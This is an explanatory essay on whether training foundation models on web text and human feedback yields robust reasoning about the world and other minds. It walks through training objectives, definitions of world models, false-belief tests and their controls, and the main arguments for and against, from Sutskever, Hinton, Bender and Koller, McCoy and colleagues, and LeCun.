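# Whether scaling foundation models on web data and human feedback yields robust reasoning about the world and other minds

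## The claim in dispute and the terms it uses

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns mainly from text and can answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities reflect robust reasoning. Some think that a network that predicts human text well enough must have acquired a working model of the world the text describes and of the people who wrote it. Others think it only appears to reason, and that this appearance breaks down on unfamiliar problems.

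In *Building machines that learn and think with people* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues ask what it would take for an AI system to serve as a "thought partner". It should understand us, be understandable to us, and know enough about the world to share common ground with us. One route, they write, is to scale up foundation models on human demonstrations, human feedback and traces of human thought from the web. In their judgment, this route has produced systems that "accurately mimic human behaviour", for example by writing fluent text, but "do not robustly simulate human cognition", which would include "explicitly reasoning about the world or other minds".

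Experimenters can test whether a system reasons "robustly" without looking inside it, by changing the problem and checking whether the reasoning still holds up. Whether it reasons "explicitly" depends on how it does the reasoning, and a network might in principle reason very reliably with nothing inside it that Collins and colleagues would call an explicit model. The article is a Perspective, an argument based on other people's experiments, so its claim is as strong as those experiments and the ones that followed.

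There are three positions on this claim. The imitation view, expressed in the quoted sentence, is that scaling on human text and feedback produces models that copy the products of thought but cannot reason robustly. The prediction view is that a network that learns to predict text accurately also learns a model of the world and of minds, because text is "a projection of the world", as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever put it. The hybrid view, which Collins and colleagues also hold, is that foundation models should be combined with explicit probabilistic models and search.

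Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The respondents split almost evenly.

### How developers train the models

The claim names its ingredients, and each of them belongs to a stage of training. Web text comes first, in pretraining. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of the probability on "be". The probability of a whole passage $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these single predictions, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights:

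$$P_\theta(x)=P_\theta(x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P_\theta(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as the negative logarithm of those probabilities, averaged over the training texts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

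The loss at each step depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Developers repeat this calculation over corpora that often contain trillions of words.

The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

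The loss measures how well a network predicts tokens. It does not specify what the network has to compute to predict them well, and the later stages of training optimise for other things. The dispute therefore cannot be settled by saying that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls this move the "redescription fallacy".

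Developers next train the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They use the same next-token loss, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 demonstrations.

Human feedback then enters through comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a single number $r$. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

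$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to about 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs.

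In the last step of the classic recipe the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too hard drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

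Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ its answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the saved copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective accounts for whether an answer is true only to the extent that the people who compared answers noticed and cared.

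Since about 2024, developers have added a training stage that checks whether answers are correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model gets the reward if its final number is 77, regardless of its reasoning. For code, the check is a set of tests that the model's code must pass. The developer samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model's weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats the process, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions.

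Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term in autumn 2024, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use the method successfully. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Many recipes for such models drop the drift penalty, because a correct answer is harder to fake than a pleasing one. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing time as its pretraining, and the share has grown since. For several 2026 models, developers first train a set of specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge them into one.

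### Two readings of the claim

*Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the article by Collins and colleagues on 23 August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The training recipe they describe does not include verifiable rewards. Their claim therefore has a narrow reading, about web data and human feedback alone, and a broad reading, about foundation models as laboratories now build them.

Evidence on current models bears directly only on the broad reading. If a reasoning model of 2026 passed every test of reasoning about other minds that anyone could devise, that would refute the broad claim. The narrow one might survive, since the newer training could have supplied what the older recipe lacked. Testing the narrow claim requires base models, chat models from before the change, or the same model before and after the extra stage. Even then, the training data seldom consists only of web data and human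 feedback. For example, the million or so instruction examples used to train Tülu 3 came mostly from other language models, including GPT-4o.

How much the readings differ depends on what the later training stages do. Lambert describes an "elicitation" theory, in which training after pretraining mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, a reasoning model's success also counts against the narrow claim, because the ability came from predicting text. But Lambert expects the theory to hold only when this later training is light, and no longer for frontier models that undergo extensive reinforcement learning.

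### World models, theory of mind and robustness

"World model" has no agreed definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes before proposing a formal one. In reinforcement learning, the term is used fairly strictly. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. Language models may never act in the environment they describe, so a slightly wider definition fits the dispute better: an internal model of how part of the world works that the system can use to predict what would happen, including in cases it has not seen before.

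The last condition matters because weaker things can pass for a world model. Mitchell borrows a scale from the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas that uses the solar system as its example. At the bottom is a look-up table, which holds answers to a fixed list of questions. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too, but not what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. A simulator that includes gravity can. Two researchers can therefore agree about what a network contains but disagree about whether it has a world model, because one counts a map as a world model and the other requires a simulator.

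It also matters whether the system uses what it contains. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes criteria and illustrates them with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends out motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate state that matches the robot's position on a floor plan, and that state is enough to determine the commands. The criteria also require that the match not follow trivially from the data or the task. If the camera image had the coordinates printed in one corner, finding them inside the network would be little evidence of a world model.

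Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their actions on that basis. People use it whenever they choose their words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that speakers adapt what they say to what they believe their listeners already know.

A system's reasoning is robust if its answers stay the same when irrelevant details of a problem change, and change correctly when relevant ones do. Mitchell gives an example, from before large language models, of a system that failed the first condition. A network had learned to play the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. The second condition is needed because a system that gave the same answer to every problem would meet the first without understanding anything.

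Millière and Buckner apply psychologists' distinction between performance, what a system does on a given test, and competence, the underlying ability. A model can pass a test because similar questions were in its training data, and it can fail because of an unrelated obstacle even if it has the ability being tested.

### Sally, Anne and the control

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 for young children. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there.

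The true-belief control is the same story except that Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. Three simple rules for answering give the following results.

| Rule for answering | Sally is away (right answer: basket) | Sally watches (right answer: box) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the marble's first location | right | wrong |
| Name the marble's present location | wrong | right |
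| Name the place where Sally last saw it | right | right |

A system that always names the first location would answer every false-belief story correctly without representing Sally's beliefs. If the test also included an equal number of control stories, the system would score 50%, the same as chance. A false-belief score without its control is therefore almost no evidence that a system represents beliefs.

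A system can also succeed by using patterns in the wording. If the basket always comes up last in the text, for example, the system can repeat the last place mentioned. Trott and colleagues built a set of 192 passages in 2023 to prevent this, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) both test language models on it. The set has 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the final sentence refers to what the character believes or only to where the character looks, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. Every passage mentions each location exactly twice. The experimenters compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two locations as the next words.

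*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) shows how much a shortcut can inflate a score. It used questions about colours to test a small 3-billion-weight model that cannot follow second-order beliefs (what one character thinks another believes). The model scored 0.94 when a question mentioned only one colour and copying it was enough. When a question mentioned two colours, the model scored 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from choosing between them at random, because it tended to give the true colour instead of the believed one.

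A further difficulty is that recent models have seen the test before. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes write, while working through a story, that it is a classic false-belief test. A model that recognises the story may simply recall the well-known answer. The paper argues that this probably does not explain the good scores, because recognition would not account for the improvement on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. The control tests for recall directly, because the well-known answer is wrong there.

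A model could still pass both versions by using a more complex shortcut. For example, a rule that names the basket whenever Sally leaves the room, and the box otherwise, answers both correctly while ignoring what she saw. Detecting this rule requires another variation, such as a story in which Sally leaves and then watches Anne through the window.

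## The case that prediction at scale yields models of the world and of minds

People write because something happened, or because they want or believe something. If their words depend on events and on their state of mind, a network can predict the words better by working out both. Training that rewards only better prediction will then push the network towards doing so.

Sutskever gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He argued that a network trained to predict text learns more than statistical correlations, because to compress them really well it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). That process includes people, with their hopes, dreams and motivations. He said that later training with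 human feedback teaches the network how to behave and adds no new knowledge. Because his claim is about pretraining on text, it bears directly on the narrow reading of what Collins and colleagues wrote.

He did not claim that the result was already robust. Asked whether GPT-4 could reason, he suggested that reasoning was hard to define and might still be on the horizon, and he called reliability the frontier, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

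Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks in whose Toronto laboratory Sutskever worked as a student, makes a stronger claim. He says a system has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a blog post, quotes him as saying "That's the only way". Hinton's confidence goes back to a tiny language model he introduced in 1985. He told a conference covered by R&D World that he meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. According to the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the network used its errors in predicting the next word to learn a set of features for each word and how those features interact. It stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed sentences it had never seen.

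So prediction can produce more than memorization, at least in a very small domain. Whether understanding is the *only* way to predict well is a separate question, which a toy case makes clearer.

### A box of coins or cloth

Suppose a text describes a closed box that is equally likely to hold coins or cloth. Someone shakes it. If it holds coins, the text says "rattled" with probability 0.8; if it holds cloth, with probability 0.2. Otherwise the text says the box made no sound. Later the text names the contents, and the model has to predict that word. Bayes' rule gives the right probability after a rattle:

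$$P(\text{coins}\mid\text{rattled})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8$$

The same calculation gives 0.2 after silence. The table shows the average loss on the word for the contents, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), for three models that treat silence as the mirror image of a rattle.

| Probability given to "coins" after a rattle | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the clue) | 0.693 |
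| 0.8 (uses the clue correctly) | 0.500 |
| 0.99 (overreacts to the clue) | 0.929 |

The model saves 0.193 nats by using the clue, and it loses more by jumping to conclusions than by ignoring the clue altogether. This holds in general. If the true probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $q$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i = H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$, here 0.500 nats, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second part is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Training therefore favours the probabilities that someone reasoning correctly about the hidden contents would give.

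But the loss depends only on the probabilities. A network that has memorised "after *rattled*, put 0.8 on *coins*" has the same loss of 0.500 as one that infers the contents of the box, even though it has no representation of a box, of anything inside it, or of why coins make a noise. Hinton's "only way" is too strong for this case.

Defenders of the prediction view can reply that real text is more varied than this. Suppose the story includes ten shakes instead of one. Each rattle multiplies the odds of coins by four and each silence divides them by four, so after $k$ rattles and $m$ silences the odds are $4^{k-m}$ to one. A table of memorised links needs an entry for each of the 1,024 possible sequences, while a running tally needs only one number. The story could also have someone empty and refill the box halfway through, so that the tally has to restart, or it could add a second box. Each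 new kind of story breaks another rule about words, and at some point the most efficient way to handle them all is to keep a record of what is in each box. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can memorise only a limited amount, and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often the unusual stories appear. In Sutskever's own example, a model must predict the next word of a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is". With eight suspects, a model that has not followed the plot has a loss of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, on that word, and a model that has solved the crime has almost none. Averaged over a novel of 80,000 words, solving the crime reduces the loss by less than 0.00003 nats per word. Better spelling and grammar reduce it far more, so a network will learn those first.

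Scale matters to the argument because, as a network learns the easy predictions, more of its remaining room for improvement lies in the hard ones. A large enough network trained on enough text should eventually learn those too, but we can't tell from the argument how far a given network has got. A sceptic can say that it has learned only a collection of counts and associations that covers familiar kinds of story. Millière and Buckner describe a similar position, on which models succeed on cases that resemble their training examples and generalise unreliably beyond them. Sutskever himself has become more reserved about how well models generalise, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

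### What text teaches about minds

The box example also shows why predicting text might require a model of other people. Anna shakes the box, hears it rattle and leaves the room. Ben then takes out the coins and puts in cloth. The likely next word is "coins" after "Anna expected to find" and "cloth" after "Ben knew that the box now held". To predict both, the network needs a record of what Anna has had the chance to learn as well as a record of what the box contains. This is a false-belief task, and similar situations are common in novels, gossip and court reports because people enjoy stories in which someone acts on outdated information.

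Language also has words for mental states, such as "think", "forget" and "pretend". Psychologists have run training studies on whether hearing more of these verbs promotes theory of mind in children, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* draws on that literature. If language helps children develop theory of mind, a system that learns from vastly more language than any child hears might develop much of it without social interaction.

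Sutskever drew the same conclusion in an earlier interview with Patel in March 2023. He said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce their behaviour, and that all of those "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He added that a good enough network should be able to predict what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person existed. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people.

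The box does not support this last step. If most writers misjudge something, the predictor with the lowest loss repeats their mistake. It might also have to represent the truth to predict who gets it wrong and when, but training does not reward it for outputting that truth. And where a story states Anna's belief outright, the predictor can get it right by copying.

*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives a more modest defence. People build models of the world by acting in it, then pass on parts of those models through language, which is how someone who has never been to Antarctica can know a good deal about it. The paper argues that nothing seems to prevent a language model from acquiring parts of our world model in the same way, even though it could not have built them itself. Its grasp of the world would be indirect, because it would depend on human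 language, which in turn depends on the world.

The paper supports this with evidence that language models behave like people. One example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million decisions by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the unmodified Llama and the specialised models psychologists had built, including for new participants and for experiments with altered cover stories. The paper infers from such similarities that language models and people have similar internal models, on the principle that similar behaviour in similar environments implies similar internal models.

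This inference is the weakest part of the argument, because the dispute is over whether behaviour reveals the model behind it. Collins and colleagues grant that foundation models mimic human behaviour accurately, and Centaur's developers trained it on human choices. The paper itself claims only a partial and imperfect world model, and it answers "probably no" to whether such a model amounts to genuine understanding.

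### Language models as a special case of world models

Another defence starts from definitions instead of evidence. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, points out that "world model" has a formal definition, which requires a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. Language models fit this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is choosing a token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Dubois concludes that language models are a "degenerate special case" of world models, with tight restrictions such as allowing only token sequences as states and single tokens as actions.

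The mapping is correct but proves very little, because a program that picks words at random fits it equally well. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy, the part that chooses the next token. Yann LeCun, who wants to replace language models with systems that predict abstract states of the world, said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Under Dubois's mapping, the immediate consequence of a language model's action is one more token in the text.

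Dubois replies to LeCun that tokens are only the interface, and that the actual world model is in the network's internal activity. This empirical claim depends on experiments on internal representations, not on the definition of a world model.

The idea has more substance when the text itself records actions and their results. Take a log of someone working at a computer, in which each command $a$ is followed by what the screen then showed, $s$. The probability of the log is a product of next-token predictions, which fall into two groups:

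$$P(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)=P(s_0)\cdot P(a_0\mid s_0)\cdot \underbrace{P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)}_{\text{what the command does}}\cdot \underbrace{P(a_1\mid s_0,a_0,s_1)}_{\text{what the person does next}}\cdots$$

The first marked factor is a transition function for the computer, and the second a model of the user. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that one objective, applied to varied enough data, may teach a network a mixture of models of actions, dynamics and interactions. It adds that further training on records of interaction can improve a model's predictions of the results of actions, which suggests that models don't fully learn this from general text.

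### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what a good policy has to contain. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

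From the choices of such an agent, an observer can work out how the environment behaves. Take a robot whose grip on a machine part succeeds with probability 0.7, a number the observer does not know. The observer tells the robot to try the grip ten times and to achieve one of two results: at most $r$ successes, or more than $r$. The robot has to commit itself with its first move, say by pressing a left button for "at most" and a right button for "more". With $r=6$, "at most six" has a probability of only 0.35, so the best robot presses right. With $r=7$, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, and it presses left. From the switch alone, the observer can conclude that the grip works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More trials narrow the range, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome. For an imperfect agent, the error of the recovered probability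 $\hat P$ has an upper limit:

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and about 0.02 for depth 1,000. To reach distant goals reliably, an agent must have learned, in some form, how its environment works. Short-sighted agents don't need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in a single step while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

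They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

For language models, the result depends on competence at long sequences of goals, and it does not show whether predicting text produces that competence. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

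*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The extension requires goals that refer to the real state of the world, because an agent whose goals refer only to its observations can be optimal without knowing that state. A language model observes text and is scored on text in much of its training, so this exception may well apply to it.

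Real agents also perform unevenly. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for a suboptimal agent that decides from its current state alone, no limit on the failure rate below 100% holds across goals of every depth. They therefore test single transitions, such as the login step on which a long web task depends, and show that success on goals built around one transition guarantees an accurate model of that transition. They note that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world that its plans never involve.

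## The case that it yields imitation without a model

Sceptics of the prediction view make several claims that people often confuse. Some say that text cannot convey meaning, or that it records too little of the physical world. Others say that training on prediction leaves lasting habits, or that speaking well is a different ability from thinking well. Answering one claim may not answer the others. For example, training a model on images as well as text might supply what text lacks but leave the habits of prediction in place.

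### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it is trained on. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, and that intention concerns something outside language.

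In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus falls back on a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what any of these words refer to and cannot help.

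The emergency tests two abilities. Picking out a stick from a pile of objects requires linking the word to the thing. Giving useful advice requires knowing how sticks and bears behave. People have written a great deal about that, but this octopus has only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could still say that A supplies the meaning when she reads the advice, but then the dispute is no longer about what the system can do.

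Bender and Koller also argue that, without understanding meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a network could instead learn a procedure from text alone, such as the running tally in the box example, which works on sequences that weren't in the training text.

Bender and Koller's second example uses the programming language Java, where the meaning of a program is the output it gives for each input. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted the point but replied that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the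 tests. Next-token prediction does not need this help. When a test specifies the value of `add(2, 3)`, the model lowers its loss by predicting 5, and over many such tests it lowers its loss most by learning what the functions do. Web text is therefore not pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, so their argument gives only limited support even to the narrow reading of the claim by Collins and colleagues.

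Bender and Koller's argument gives less support to the broad reading, because it exempts systems that learn from text paired with something else, such as photographs. Developers now train foundation models on images, let them run code and read the results, and reward them when their programs pass tests. The argument gives no reason to think such models cannot learn what words and programs refer to. It applies more strongly to speakers' intentions, because a passing test shows what a program does but not whether the user wanted that.

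### The marks of prediction

On the training texts themselves, a table of counts achieves the lowest possible loss. For each context, it records how often each token came next:

$$P(\text{token}\mid\text{context})=\frac{\text{number of times the token follows the context}}{\text{number of times the context occurs}}$$

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares this table of next-token counts with the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of open base models with up to 12 billion weights. In a sample of training passages of varied length and frequency, the models matched the table almost perfectly on 20%. Agreement generally rose with model size and training, but on many other passages the models differed substantially from the table. The table gives no prediction for a context outside the corpus, and a string of 20 or more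 tokens seldom occurs twice. A useful model must therefore do something besides counting, but the comparison doesn't show what that is.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of next-token prediction, or autoregression, in tasks where probability should not matter. They compared language models to the human back, which aches because it evolved for walking on four legs and we walk on two. Similarly, a network trained to predict internet text should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text or when the task is rare online.

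One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way for any message. The encoded messages were 100 sentences from a news site, versions with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and shuffled versions of those. After both changes, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the least likely. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

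Rare tasks caused similar errors. Internet forums hide spoilers with rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which makes it over 100 times more common online than the same cipher with a shift of 12. In one example with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded a sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

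McCoy and colleagues explain the first effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\cdot P(\text{answer})$$

If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor, how well an answer fits the code, would be zero for every wrong answer, and it would not matter how common each answer was. But suppose it has learned the cipher slightly imprecisely, so that the right answer fits the code only 100 times better than a rival does. If the rival is 1,000 times more likely as English, the network will favor that fluent but wrong answer by ten to one.

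GPT-4 failed the first condition for robustness, that irrelevant changes should not affect performance. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and they deliberately used simple prompts that did not bring out the models' best performance. The *PNAS* version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped…* (2024), extends the finding to five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

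Reasoning training reduced the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 in September 2024. Its accuracy on ciphers was 47% for the least likely messages and 92% for the most likely. It handled rare tasks almost as well as common ones, but sometimes used more tokens. For instance, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first letters, but used far more tokens to do so. On harder versions of two tasks, the gap in accuracy between rare and common variants returned.

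*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports related failures in a test of how far models can count items in a list. One frontier model counted correctly up to 89 items when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Commas are far more common separators, so the gap fits McCoy and colleagues' account, although the way the model splits text into tokens could also produce it. Across 77 models with a reasoning mode, the median gain from switching it on was zero, while the number of tokens grew by a median factor of 224.

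*Rashid* (2026) describes a harder task, in which GPT-5.1 had to decipher text without being told the cipher or the language. When the text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it consistently guessed English. Most people would fail to decode these texts too, but the model's wrong guesses were all biased towards English, the most common language online.

Two findings weaken the conclusion that such habits rule out reasoning. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed a comparison task and an arithmetic task into pretraining text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned the rare tasks when smaller ones did not, so how rare a task can be and still be learned depends on the size of the network. People also rely on familiar patterns. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the preferences of 42 open models helped predict which of 433 everyday reasoning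 problems people got right, even after the analysis accounted for how common the wording was. If uneven performance showed that a system had no model of the world, it would show the same about people.

As a remedy, McCoy and colleagues suggest giving the language model a component that does not work with probabilities, such as one that runs Python code. A short program decodes rot-13 equally well whatever the message is.

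### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem lies in the data. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes an earlier essay in which he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system that learns only from language could not come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun has since left Meta to lead AMI, which builds world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion.

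LeCun supports this view with a calculation, reported by Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second passing along the optic nerve. LeCun puts both totals at about 100 terabytes. The exact sums are:

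$$\text{text: } (20\text{ to }30)\times10^{12}\times 3\text{ bytes}=60\text{ to }90\text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000\times3{,}600\text{ s}\times 2\text{ megabytes/s}\approx115\text{ terabytes}$$

The arithmetic holds as a rough estimate, but its conclusion does not follow from the totals. If the child and the model receive similar amounts of data, the model's shortcomings must come from the kind of data or from how the model learns, rather than from too little data.

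Bytes are also a poor measure of information. By LeCun's count, an hour of staring at a blank wall delivers 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 30,000 novels of 80,000 words each. Successive moments of vision are mostly alike, whereas people write down what they think is worth telling. The repetition may be useful, because it lets a child learn which things stay the same when the view changes, but that is an argument about the structure of the data, and counting bytes doesn't support it. Children born blind receive far less sensory data and still learn to reason about objects and people, though touch and movement give them a contact with the world that text does not.

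LeCun's alternative is to predict abstract representations of sensory input, in a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder $f$ turns each observation, such as a second of video, into a list of numbers. A predictor $g$ takes the numbers for the present observation $x$ and an action $a$, and predicts the numbers for the next observation $y$. Training reduces the error:

$$\left\|\,g(f(x),a)-f(y)\,\right\|^2$$

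A system that predicts representations of a street scene, rather than every pixel, can ignore leaves moving in the wind and keep track of the cars. A system that predicted every pixel would use much of its capacity on the leaves. Predicting representations could also reduce the error to zero if every observation had the same representation, so training needs a way to keep the representations different. To plan, the system runs possible actions through the predictor and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

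The argument about pixels applies only weakly to language models, because words are already abstract. Someone who writes "the car turned left" has left out details such as the leaves on the trees. The more serious problem is that writers also rarely state what every reader knows, such as the fact that a carrot cannot stir soup.

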